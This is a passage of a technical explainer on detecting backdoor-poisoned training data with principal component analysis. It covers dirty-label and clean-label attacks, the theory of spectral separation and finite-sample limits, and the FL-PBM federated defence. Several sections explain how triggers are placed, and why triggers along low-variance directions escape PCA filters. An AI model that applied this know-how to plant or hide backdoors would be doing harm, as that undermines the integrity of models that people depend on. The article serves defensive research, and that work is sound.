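# Finding Poisoned Training Data with Principal Component Analysis, Without Labels

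## Backdoor poisoning, principal component analysis, and what "without labels" means

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training examples. Some poisoning attacks make the model less accurate, which a test on fresh data will usually reveal. A backdoor attack is harder to notice because it leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged. It trains the model to give an output the attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input.

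Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for finding the directions in which a dataset varies most. Researchers have used it to search training sets for examples that an attacker has added or altered, because those examples can add variance in a direction where clean data have little. No one has to identify the clean examples beforehand.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the standard example of a backdoor in *BadNets*, using 8,612 images of American road signs. They pasted a small image about the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) onto pictures of stop signs, changed the labels from "stop" to "speed limit", and added the altered pictures to the training set. The networks they trained, one for each sticker, classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. The networks' average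 accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network with no backdoor, so a routine accuracy check would have raised little suspicion. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

The network learns the backdoor through ordinary training. Every stop sign picture labeled "speed limit" has the sticker, and nothing else in those pictures explains the label, so the network learns to rely on the sticker. Each doctored picture is a poisoned sample. Because the poisoned samples carry a wrong class label, this is a dirty-label attack. "Speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants the model to give triggered inputs. The attack success rate is the fraction of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

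Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays somebody else to train the network, which lets the attacker interfere with everything. The usual threat model for data filtering is narrower. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) repeats the stop-sign attack with an attacker who can change some of the training samples and their labels but cannot interfere with the training process or the finished model. Such an attacker could be a dishonest data curator or crowd worker. The paper also tests a text version, in which positive film reviews are given a made-up signature and labelled negative.

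The defender in this threat model collects the data, trains the model and can inspect both, but has no trusted set of clean examples to compare against. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists limited access to such a set among the practical constraints on any defence. Some early proposals assumed that a large one was available. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues point to defences that required 10,000 to 60,000 verified images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with only 60,000 training images.

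Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) assumes full knowledge of the network's architecture and training algorithm. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes the attacker knows nothing about the model or the other training data, yet its attack on face recognition succeeded more than 90% of the time with about 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000.

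### Clean-label attacks

In a dirty-label attack, anyone who looks at the picture can see that the stop sign has the wrong label. The attack also requires access to the labelling process, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out. A clean-label attack avoids both problems by using poisoned samples whose labels look correct.

The naive method, which puts the trigger on images that already belong to the target class (stickers on speed-limit signs, say) and leaves their labels alone, hardly works. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes of 5,000. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network could already recognise the images from their normal content, so learning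 the trigger would have done little to reduce its training error.

To fix this, they made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One version used a generative network to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other made small changes to the pixels, calculated to raise the error of a separately trained classifier. A person would still accept the label, but the network now relied on the trigger. With the pixel changes, 75 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed more than 50% of the time on half the classes.

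That is a weaker result than the dirty-label attack gives for the same effort, since Turner and colleagues found it very effective with about 75 images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the same trade-off across the later literature, where clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often.

The poison share, ε, is the fraction of samples in a group that are poisoned, so the group must be specified. Those 75 images are 1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the whole training set. This tenfold difference can greatly affect a method that looks for unusual variance.

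### PCA step by step

PCA starts with n samples x₁, …, xₙ, each a list of d numbers. These may be the raw pixel values of an image or a learned representation, meaning the vector of internal activations a neural network produces for an input. PCA then runs as follows.

1. Centre the data. Compute the mean, μ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ, and subtract it from every sample.
2. Form the covariance matrix, C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ. This is a d-by-d table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each measurement, and the other entries record how pairs of measurements vary together.
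3. Find the eigenvectors, the unit-length directions v that satisfy C v = λ v, and sort them by their eigenvalues λ, largest first.
4. Project each centred sample onto the directions of interest. Its coordinate along direction vₖ is zᵢₖ = vₖᵀ(xᵢ − μ).

*Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) shows why the method uses eigenvectors. The variance of the data along a unit direction a is aᵀCa. Maximising this variance subject to aᵀa = 1 leads to the equation Ca = λa, and at any solution the variance is aᵀCa = λ. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction along which the data spread most, called the leading component. Software often computes the same direction from a singular value decomposition of the centred data matrix, which is why some papers call it the "top singular vector".

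Most users of PCA want a compact description of their data, so they keep the first few components and discard the rest. They assume that the directions of large variance carry the structure of interest and the others carry mostly noise, an assumption that *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) states explicitly. Poison detection needs the more specific assumption that the direction of largest variance is related to the poison.

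If it does, a simple outlier score follows. Tran and colleagues give each sample the squared length of its projection on the leading component v:

τᵢ = (vᵀ(xᵢ − μ))²

The projection is squared because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so the poison may lie on either side of the mean. The defender ranks the samples by τ, removes the highest-scoring ones and retrains on the rest. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many samples as they assume the attacker could have poisoned. This discards some clean data but improves the chance of catching all the poison.

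A familiar fault of PCA is that a few extreme observations can distort the components badly. Jolliffe and Cadima describe a long effort to build robust variants that resist such observations, but the outlier score depends on the distortion. If the poisoned samples do not pull the leading component towards themselves, a large projection on it is not evidence that a sample is poisoned.

### Why the residual is a different test

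A good deal of PCA-based anomaly detection measures something close to the opposite. The analyst keeps the first k components as the columns of a matrix P, treats the space they span as normal, and looks at what remains of a sample after projection:

r = (I − PPᵀ)(x − μ)

The squared length ‖r‖² is the squared prediction error, also known as the Q statistic. *Study of Anomaly Detection Based on Randomized Subspace Methods in IP Networks* (2017) applies this statistic to computer-network traffic and raises an alarm when the value exceeds a threshold. The test relies on the assumption, stated in *Abnormal Subspace Sparse PCA for Anomaly Detection and Interpretation* (2016), that normal data have almost no length outside the leading components.

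The two measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose 95 clean samples scatter around (0, 0) with a variance of 1 in each coordinate, and 5 poisoned samples scatter with the same variance around (0, 10). The mean of all 100 is (0, 0.5). The variance along the first coordinate is 1, but the gap between the groups raises it to 5.75 along the second, so the leading component lies along the second coordinate. A poisoned sample at (0, 10) gets an outlier score of 90.25, and a clean one at (0, 0) gets 0.25. With one component retained, both have a residual of zero.

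If the variance in the first coordinate rises to 25 and nothing else changes, the first coordinate becomes the leading component. Both samples then score zero, and their residuals are 90.25 and 0.25. The poisoned sample has not moved, but the score no longer separates it from the other sample, while the residual now does.

An analyst might therefore compute both. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025), which evaluates anonymised data, plots each observation by its distance within the retained components and its distance from them. It calls a point a "good leverage" outlier if it lies far out within the components but close to the space they span, because a few components reconstruct it well. A tight cluster of poisoned samples that determines the leading component would look much the same, despite being harmful.

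*Quantum Spectral Anomaly Detection* (2026), in its account of the classical methods, describes the residual as the default test for whether a sample lies outside the space of normal data. This makes sense when the retained components describe normal data. But a backdoor defender has no clean set and must fit PCA to a mixture of clean and poisoned samples. If one of the retained components reflects the poison, the residual test treats that component as part of normal data.

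### Three meanings of "without labels"

Papers on poison detection use "unsupervised" and "without labels" for different situations, and a method that works in one may not work in the others.

In the narrowest sense, "without labels" means that PCA's objective does not use class labels, the categories attached to training examples. The formulas above contain the inputs x but no labels. *FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for choosing PCA in its defence for federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Backdoor attacks may have made the class labels unreliable, so a method that does not use them looks safer.

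But their procedure sorts the samples by class label and runs PCA on each class separately. Tran and colleagues also sort by the given label, and the representations they analyse come from a network trained on those labels. The complete defence therefore depends on class labels, even though PCA itself does not use them.

Sorting the data by its given labels helps the defender even though the poisoned samples are mislabeled, because a dirty-label attack puts them all in the target class. In the CIFAR-10 attack that Tran and colleagues ran, 250 poisoned images were equivalent to 5% of a class but only 0.5% of the full training set. Sorting also placed them among images of a different kind of object.

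"Without labels" can also mean without poison labels, which mark each example as poisoned or clean. A defender doesn't have these, but may still need other knowledge about the poison. Tran and colleagues' procedure requires an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, and one of the tests that Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose assumes that less than half of a class is poisoned. Researchers who plant the poison themselves do have poison labels, and need them to calculate the true positive rate (the fraction of poisoned samples flagged) and the false positive rate (the fraction of clean samples flagged). It is fair to use the labels to evaluate a method this way, but using them to choose the cut-off or the number of components would give the method information that a real defender lacks.

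In its broadest sense, "without labels" means that the data have no class labels at all, as with raw text or images gathered from the web. There is then no target class to sort by, so the poison share is a fraction of the whole collection. Experiments on such data are needed to determine whether PCA still finds the poison. The distinction between dirty-label and clean-label attacks no longer applies, since there are no class labels to falsify.

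### The case for leaving labels out

The obvious alternative is a supervised filter, which involves training a classifier, running it over the training set and inspecting the samples with the highest loss, meaning those whose labels fit its predictions worst. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples and applied it to a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned with wrong labels. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random selection of 300 would have included fewer than one on average. The filter missed most of the poison, but it was a useful start against a dirty-label attack, since finding a single stickered stop sign with the wrong label might prompt a closer look.

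The filter also depended on 1,024 verified examples. Without them, the defender has to train the filter on the suspect data, and the filter learns the backdoor along with everything else. Turner and colleagues tracked the loss on a training set with 300 clean-label poisoned images. Throughout training, the poisoned images had about the same loss as clean ones, and often a much lower one. Their loss stayed high when the trigger was removed, so the trigger had made them easy to classify. Those measurements come from a clean-label attack, but the reasoning also applies to dirty-label attacks. A network that classifies more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits will not flag a stickered stop sign with that label as unusual.

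The defender's test data contain no triggers, so a backdoor does not measurably reduce accuracy on them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues therefore conclude that filters that judge a training sample by its effect on accuracy do not apply to backdoor attacks.

Counting labels is unlikely to reveal the poison either. Fifty extra faces among 600,000 are less than 0.01% of the data. In CIFAR-10, 75 relabelled images would enlarge a class of 5,000 by 1.5%, and real datasets are seldom balanced closely enough for anyone to notice such an increase. A clean-label attack that alters images already in the target class does not change the counts at all.

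This is a reasonable case for looking at the inputs instead of the labels, but it is easy to overstate. Wehbi and colleagues describe PCA as particularly robust to mislabelled or backdoored samples because it does not rely on class labels. For mislabelling alone, that is true in a limited sense. If an attacker changes only the labels, PCA on the pooled data gives the same result as before, so the attack cannot mislead PCA, but PCA cannot detect the attack either. A backdoor attacker also changes the inputs, which are the only data PCA uses. Ignoring the labels also discards what may be the best clue in a dirty-label attack, the mismatch between picture and label. If a stop sign with a sticker on it is labelled as something else, PCA on the pooled data can use only the image, which differs from other stop signs by a few unusual pixels.

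The method depends on the assumption, stated by Wehbi and colleagues, that poisoned samples tend to disturb the natural variance structure of clean data. A sticker changes some pixels, but so do shade, distance and camera angle, which affect every picture, while the sticker appears in only a few. The outlier score can work only if the disturbance from poisoning is large enough, relative to this ordinary variation, to turn the leading component towards the difference between poisoned and clean samples.

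## Mathematical results: when the leading component points at the poison

Whether the leading component points towards the poison depends on the poison share ε, the mean shift Δ and the spread of the clean samples. The formula for the covariance matrix of the clean and poisoned samples together combines these three quantities, and most of the theory of PCA-based detection follows from it.

### The covariance of a mixture

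Consider a group of samples, such as all the images with one class label, in which a fraction ε is poisoned. The clean samples have mean μ_clean and covariance Σ_clean, and the poisoned ones have mean μ_poison and covariance Σ_poison. The mean shift is Δ = μ_clean − μ_poison.

The mean of the whole group is μ = (1−ε)μ_clean + εμ_poison. Subtracting it from the mean of each part gives:

μ_clean − μ = εΔ

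μ_poison − μ = −(1−ε)Δ

The overall mean therefore lies between the two, and close to the clean one when ε is small. PCA measures spread around this overall mean. For the clean samples, that changes the covariance from Σ_clean to Σ_clean + ε²ΔΔᵀ. For the poisoned samples, it becomes Σ_poison + (1−ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Weighting the two by their shares, and using (1−ε)ε² + ε(1−ε)² = ε(1−ε), gives the covariance of the mixture:

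Σ_mix = (1−ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first term is the variation of the clean data, which is barely reduced when ε is small. The second is the spread of the poisoned samples, which contributes little unless they vary much more than the clean ones in some direction. The second term matters if an attacker uses two triggers that push samples in opposite directions, because Δ can then be close to zero, and any trace of the attack is in Σ_poison.

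PCA-based detection relies on the third term. Along a unit direction a, it adds a variance of ε(1−ε)(aᵀΔ)². This is largest along Δ, where it equals ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², and zero at right angles to Δ. The added variance grows with the square of the shift but, for small ε, only in proportion to the poison share, so an attacker who uses a quarter as many poisoned samples must double the shift to add the same variance.

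*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) uses a related decomposition to argue that poisoning should not be visible in the covariance of a whole dataset's inputs. The paper splits the scatter of the data into a part within classes and a part between class means. With k classes of similar size, the differences between class means can produce up to k unusually large eigenvalues without any attack. Altering a small fraction of the samples by a small amount moves the class means too little to produce another large eigenvalue.

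Their bound covers only the movement of the class means. By the formula above, the altered samples also add variance within their class, but this variance is small when the share and the alteration are both small. The argument depends on the trigger being much smaller than the differences between classes. That is reasonable for a few altered pixels, but may not hold for learned representations, where a network can magnify the trigger's effect.

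### A sufficient condition for separation

Tran and colleagues use the mixture formula to prove a lemma about when the leading component separates poisoned from clean samples. It applies to clean and poisoned distributions whose variance is at most σ² in every direction, a condition they write as Σ_clean, Σ_poison ⪯ σ²I. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then the two distributions are "ε-spectrally separable". This means that some threshold t exists for which both error rates along the leading component are below ε. Fewer than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie further than t from the overall mean, and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples lie closer than t.

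In a group of 10,000 samples with 100 poisoned, a filter set at t would catch about 99 or more of the poisoned samples and wrongly flag fewer than 99 clean ones, so almost half of the flagged samples could be clean. The defender does not know t, so they remove a fixed number of top-ranked samples. If the wrongly flagged clean samples ranked highest, removing the top 150 samples could eliminate as little as about half of the poison.

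The proof has three steps.

1. The leading component v captures most of the shift. The variance along Δ is at least ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², from the third term of the mixture formula alone, and the variance along v is at least as large because v is the direction of greatest variance. The first two terms contribute at most σ² to it. Hence ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1−ε)(vᵀΔ)². Under the lemma's condition, this implies (vᵀΔ)² ≥ ⅔‖Δ‖², which puts v within about 35 degrees of Δ.
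2. The two means are therefore far apart along v. Two thirds of 6σ²/ε is 4σ²/ε, so the distance between them is at least 2σ/√ε, while neither distribution has a standard deviation above σ.
3. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, limits the number of stragglers. At most a fraction ε of either distribution can lie σ/√ε or more from its own mean, so a threshold roughly midway between the means separates nearly all of the samples.

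Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant 6, and it is large enough only for small poison shares. At ε = 5% the proof only just works. The lemma is stated for any share below one half, but at 30% it can fail, because the overall mean moves towards the poison as the share grows and the score measures only distance from that mean. With σ = 1 and a 30% share, the lemma requires the clean and poisoned means to be at least 4.47 apart. At that minimum, the clean mean is 1.34 from the overall mean and the poisoned mean is 3.13 from it. A variance of 1 allows 30% of the clean samples to lie 1.53 further out than their mean, at 2.87, and 30% of the poisoned samples to lie 1.53 further in than theirs, at 1.60. No threshold then keeps both error rates below 30%.

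The condition requires a very large shift at the small shares that matter most in practice. The table gives the required ‖Δ‖/σ for the lemma and for the finite-sample version that Tran and colleagues prove, which replaces the 6 with 10.

| Poison share of the examined group | Required ‖Δ‖/σ, unlimited data | Required ‖Δ‖/σ, finite sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 14 |
| 1% | 24 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 77 | 100 |

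These shifts are more demanding than they look because they are measured in σ, and σ² has to cover the direction in which the data vary most. But the lemma also covers distributions with much heavier tails than most data have, so it can require a larger shift than necessary. If both distributions are Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction and the defender has unlimited data, any shift makes Δ the leading component. At ε = 1%, a shift of about 5σ then keeps both error rates below 1%, compared with 24σ in the table.

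### Checking the condition against an experiment

Tran and colleagues report enough statistics to test the lemma on two of their CIFAR-10 attacks. In one attack, they added planes with a trigger to the training set under the label "bird", and in the other they labelled cars as cats. They give the distance between the mean of the clean representations and the mean of the mixture, which is ε‖Δ‖ by the formulas above, and the leading singular values of the representations before and after poisoning.

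For the planes, the distance is 6.194. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, ε is 1/11, so ‖Δ‖ = 6.194 × 11 ≈ 68.1 and ‖Δ‖² ≈ 4,640. The leading singular value of the 5,000 clean birds is 1194.2. If this belongs to the centred data matrix, the largest clean variance is 1194.2²/5,000 ≈ 285. The lemma's threshold for ‖Δ‖² is then 6 × 285 × 11 ≈ 18,800, about four times the actual value.

| | Planes labelled "bird" | Cars labelled "cat" |
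|---|---|---|
| Distance between clean and mixed means, ε‖Δ‖ | 6.194 | 7.343 |
| Squared mean shift, ‖Δ‖² | 4,640 | 6,520 |
| Largest clean variance, σ² | 285 | 207 |
| Squared shift required by the lemma, 6σ²/ε | 18,800 | 13,700 |
| Variance added by the shift, ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² | 384 | 539 |

The calculation assumes 500 poisoned images. The table of statistics does not give the number, but the paper's plots use 500, and according to the paper, 5% was too little for these two backdoors to take hold while 10% was enough. With 250 poisoned planes, the condition would still fail, at 16,900 against 35,900.

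The paper also inconsistently describes the singular values as those of the centred data matrix in the text, but as those of the covariance matrix in the table's caption. The text's description fits the mixture formula better. If the caption were right, poisoning would have raised the leading variance for cats from 1,017 to 1,884. The shift contributes only 539, so the variance among the poisoned cars would have to be more than four times the largest clean variance. The lemma's condition is not met under either description.

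Detection still worked when the condition did not hold, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. After one round of removal, 7 of the 500 poisoned plane images remained, and no attack on the "cat" class left more than four poisoned images at this poison share.

The inequality in the first step of the proof helps explain the success. The leading variance of the mixed birds and planes is 1613.5²/5,500 ≈ 473. If the poisoned planes vary no more than the clean birds, ordinary variation accounts for at most 285 of this, and the shift must account for at least the remaining 188. The leading component is therefore within about 46 degrees of Δ, and the two means are at least 2.8 standard deviations apart along that component. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees little at that distance, but distributions without heavy tails would overlap only moderately.

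### When the poison lies in a low-variance direction

As in the earlier invented example, a large clean variance in one direction can hide a shift in another. The mixture formula shows how large the shift must be to overcome that variance. Suppose clean samples have a variance of 25 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The poisoned samples have the same variances, make up 5% of the group and sit 6 units away along the second axis. That is six standard deviations, so the second axis alone would show two separate clusters.

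The variance along the second axis is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 2.71, while the variance along the first is still 25. PCA therefore returns the first axis and misses the poison. For the second axis to be the leading component, 0.0475‖Δ‖² must exceed 25 − 1, so the shift must be above about 22.5. The lemma's condition is stricter and requires a shift above about 54.8.

In general, if Δ lies along an axis where the clean variance is λ, and the largest clean variance is λ₁, the leading component points at the poison only when ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² exceeds λ₁ − λ. Whitening removes this obstacle by making the clean variances equal. In the example, dividing the first coordinate by 5 and the second by 1 gives the clean samples a variance of 1 on both axes. The mixture then has variance 1 on the first axis and 2.71 on the second, so the second axis becomes the leading component. A sample at the poison's mean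 has an outlier score of 5.7² ≈ 32.5, compared with 0.09 for a sample at the clean mean.

If the clean covariance is invertible, whitening with it changes the variance added by the shift from ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² to ε(1−ε)ΔᵀΣ_clean⁻¹Δ. The shift is then measured relative to the spread of the clean data. This requires the clean covariance, which a defender would have to estimate from the poisoned data. Whitening with the covariance of the mixture would not work, because it would set the variance to 1 in every direction, including the poison's, and leave no leading component.

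Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) report in *SPECTRE* that this situation is common in trained networks and is why the simple PCA score failed under most of the attacks they tested. In one example, an attack with two triggers and 250 poisoned images, the first two components showed no visible difference between clean and poisoned samples. The plane that best separated them had a smaller variance.

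Attackers also have a reason to choose directions in which clean data vary little. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) studied triggers that add a fixed vector to the input. They proved that when each class is Gaussian, the most effective trigger of a given length lies along the direction in which clean data vary least. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length along it succeeds. They also simulated data with variances of 3 and 0.5 on two axes and tried triggers at five angles. The poisoned model most often gave triggered inputs the attacker's label when the trigger lay along the low-variance axis.

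In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about direction for linear models trained with squared loss when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of samples. Clean data only weakly constrain a classifier in directions where they barely vary, so poison can easily change the classifier in those directions. They found the same pattern in experiments with a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes.

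The two papers seem to disagree about trigger strength, but they test different setups. Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and at test time, and find that a longer trigger always helps the attacker. Flynn and colleagues keep the test trigger fixed, as an attacker limited to a small sticker would have to, and vary only the strength of the training trigger. As it gets stronger, the attack success rate rises to a peak and then falls, because the model can classify strongly marked samples without giving much weight to the trigger. Such an attacker has no incentive to strengthen the training trigger past the peak, but PCA would need a larger shift to work.

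These results concern the trigger's direction in the model's input. They do not establish where the poison lies in a network's learned representations, because training can stretch some directions and shrink others.

### What a finite sample can show

The mixture formula describes the true covariance, which a defender can only estimate. With few samples and many dimensions, the leading component of the estimate can differ greatly from that of the true covariance.

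The finite-sample version of the lemma requires the number of samples n to be on the order of d log n / ε, where d is the number of dimensions. It also assumes that no sample lies too far from its mean and that ε is below 25%. Under these conditions, it holds with a probability of at least 90%. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayase and colleagues, the representations have 4,096 dimensions and each class has 5,000 clean images. At ε = 5%, d/ε is about 82,000 before multiplying by the logarithm and an unspecified constant, so the guarantee does not cover experiments of this size.

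Random matrix theory describes this failure more precisely in an idealised case, where the clean samples are Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction. The true covariance has no leading component, but any finite sample has one by chance, and it points in a random direction. Its variance approaches σ²(1 + √(d/n))² as the number of dimensions d and the number of samples n grow together, which is 4σ² when d = n. Poison has to produce more variance than this noise before PCA can find it.

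In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) located the threshold for a "spiked" model, in which all but a few eigenvalues of the true covariance equal 1. The largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if a true eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √(d/n). They proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold for real data.

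Detection depends on the direction as well as the eigenvalue, and Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, covers both for real-valued data. Nadler's theorem applies to Gaussian noise plus a random multiple of one fixed vector. That multiple does not have to be Gaussian, so it can take one value for clean samples and another for poisoned ones. Write s = ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²/σ² for the variance added by the shift, relative to the noise. If s is below √(d/n), the leading sample component is, in the limit, at right angles to the true one and reveals nothing about the poison. Above the threshold, the angle θ between them satisfies:

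cos²θ = (s²n/d − 1) / (s²n/d + s)

When d = n, this simplifies to 1 − 1/s, so the alignment is zero at s = 1 and θ is still 45 degrees at s = 2. The shift needed to reach the threshold in this case is about 4.6σ at a poison share of 5%, 10σ at 1% and 32σ at 0.1%.

The lemma's condition guarantees that s is at least a little under 6 when the poison share is small, which is well above the threshold when d = n. With a hundred times as many dimensions as samples, the threshold would be 10. A shift that just met the lemma's condition for unlimited data might then not show up in the leading sample component at all, so the finite-sample version also needs a requirement on n.

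Collecting more clean data can make the poison harder to detect. If the attacker adds 50 samples to a group of 4,096-dimensional representations, the shift needed to reach the threshold is about 9.6σ when the group has 5,000 members and about 17σ when it has 50,000. The additional samples reduce the noise in the estimate, but they reduce the poisoned fraction faster. This is another reason to examine one class at a time, besides the extra variance that mixing classes adds.

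Real data are noisier in some directions than in others, so the exact thresholds do not carry over, but similar transitions occur much more widely. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (2009) proves that these transitions occur in both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors for a broad class of random matrices. Its companion paper, *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011), extends the result to rectangular matrices. Granziol and Flynn write a poisoned dataset in this form, as a random data matrix plus a rank-one matrix that adds the trigger to the poisoned samples. In each case, the threshold depends on the spectrum of the noise.

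Nadler shows that the transition is not perfectly sharp when d and n are finite, but the failure can still be sudden. The leading sample component may follow the true direction fairly well until the largest noise eigenvalue overtakes the signal eigenvalue. The component then switches to a random direction. A defender who sees only the ranked scores may not be able to tell that this has happened.

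### Backdoors and natural features

Even with unlimited data and perfect alignment, the leading component shows only that a minority of samples differs from the rest. The derivation of the mixture covariance does not assume an attacker, so if 5% of the images in a class form a natural subgroup with the same mean and covariance as the poison, the formula gives the same matrix.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this difficulty affects every detection method, because a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without assumptions about the clean data or the attack. They support this with demonstrations rather than a theorem. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The altered pictures were plausible and still correctly labelled, but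 adding a hat to other pictures made the trained model more likely to answer "cat".

Another demonstration needed no change to the training data. ImageNet has a tennis ball class, and inserting a small tennis ball into an unrelated picture can make a model classify the picture as a tennis ball. Deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. Flagging every training image with such a feature would remove much legitimate data, but a detector that ignored these features would also miss the hats.

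Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) later proved a formal impossibility result in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They consider a detector that has to decide whether a training set contains any poison. The detector is given the whole training set and the exact clean distribution, which is far more information than a real defender has. It must work for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that differ by at least a set amount. If the number of possible inputs is infinite and the two distributions may overlap even slightly, there is always some pair for which the detector does no better than chance.

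When the number of possible inputs is finite, the required size of the training set grows roughly with the square root of that number. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images, and no training set could approach the square root of that number. Pichler and colleagues stress that this rules out only universal detectors, and that methods built for particular kinds of attack can still work.

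The result does not apply to PCA because PCA is one of these narrower methods. It assumes that no natural source of variation in the examined group outweighs the poison. Khaddaj and colleagues group it with defences that assume clean and poisoned samples are separable in a network's representations, an assumption that an attacker who knows about the defence can try to violate.

One proposal is to assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". Suppose many models are trained on random subsets of the data, and let g(k) be their average performance on held-out examples with the feature when exactly k training examples have it. The feature's strength at k is the gain from one more such example, g(k+1) − g(k). The assumption is that, at a particular value of k, the backdoor is stronger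 than any other feature shared by equally many examples.

The argument for this assumption rests on the attacker's goal. A backdoor does nothing without poisoned samples and works well with all of them, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the trigger first. Hiding the poison from PCA does not get around the assumption, because the assumption concerns how the samples affect the model rather than their position in any space.

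Measuring the strength of every possible feature directly is infeasible. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10, then approximated each model's output on an example as a sum of weights, one for each example in that model's training half. The weights form a matrix that records how much each training example helps the model with each of the others. Training on poisoned samples greatly helps the model with other poisoned samples, so their weights should form a block with an unusually large sum. The paper proves that the poisoned samples are the unique solution to the search for such a block if the approximation is accurate enough and the backdoor is the strongest feature by a sufficient margin.

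Finding the exact solution is computationally intractable and requires knowing the number of poisoned samples. The practical version tries several group sizes, runs a local search from 1,000 random starting points for each, and scores every example by how often it ends up in a solution. Across eight dirty-label and clean-label attacks, a randomly chosen poisoned sample outscored a randomly chosen clean one 74% to 96% of the time. After the researchers removed the top-scoring 10% of the data (20% in one case) and retrained the model, accuracy on triggered test images was 83% to 85%, compared with 11% to 76% without the defence.

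The assumption failed once, in a dirty-label attack with many poisoned samples. Half of the training set already contained enough of them to install the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training each model on 30% of the data instead of 50% restored the signal. The rise in g that the argument relies on occurred at a smaller k than the researchers had first measured. A defender without poison labels would have no direct way to tell which fraction to use.

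Unlike PCA, the method cannot work on data without class labels, because it measures strength by how well a model predicts the given labels. It also needs thousands of training runs, while PCA on learned representations needs one.

Both methods rank samples but do not establish that an attack took place. Every dataset with any variation has a direction of largest variance, and some feature is always the strongest, so removing a fixed quota of samples discards data from clean datasets too. Pichler and colleagues point out that almost all evaluations of backdoor defences use only backdoored models, so they do not show how often a defence raises a false alarm on a clean one.

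## Experiments on raw inputs before any model is trained

Running PCA on raw inputs takes the least computation of any form of the method because it needs no training run. A defender who finds the poison can also remove it before any model learns the backdoor. The published results conflict, though. Wehbi and colleagues filtered traffic-sign images with PCA and reduced the attack success rate, which had been above 90% in most of their tests, to between 0% and about 5%. Tran and colleagues tried PCA on the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and found the signal too weak to detect.

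### How FL-PBM filters a client's images

In each round of federated learning, clients train copies of the shared model on their own data. A central server averages the updated copies and returns the result for the next round. The server has no access to the images, so a client with poisoned data can spread a backdoor to all the others through the shared model. FL-PBM therefore runs on each client before training, inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the machine that the client cannot tamper with.

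The software takes each class label in turn and works through these steps:

1. Add a harmless trigger to every image with that label.
2. Run PCA on the pixels and keep each image's coordinates along the leading components.
3. Fit a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to those coordinates and assign each image to one of them.
4. Treat the larger group as clean and the smaller one as suspect.
5. Accept the split only if its silhouette score, a measure of how well separated the groups are, exceeds 0.9.
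6. Take the harmless trigger off again and discard the suspect group.
7. Blur parts of the kept images that lie closest to the suspect group's centre, in case some poison slipped through.

The mixture model in step 3 describes the coordinates z of an image by the density

p(z) = w₁ N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + w₂ N(z; μ₂, Σ₂)

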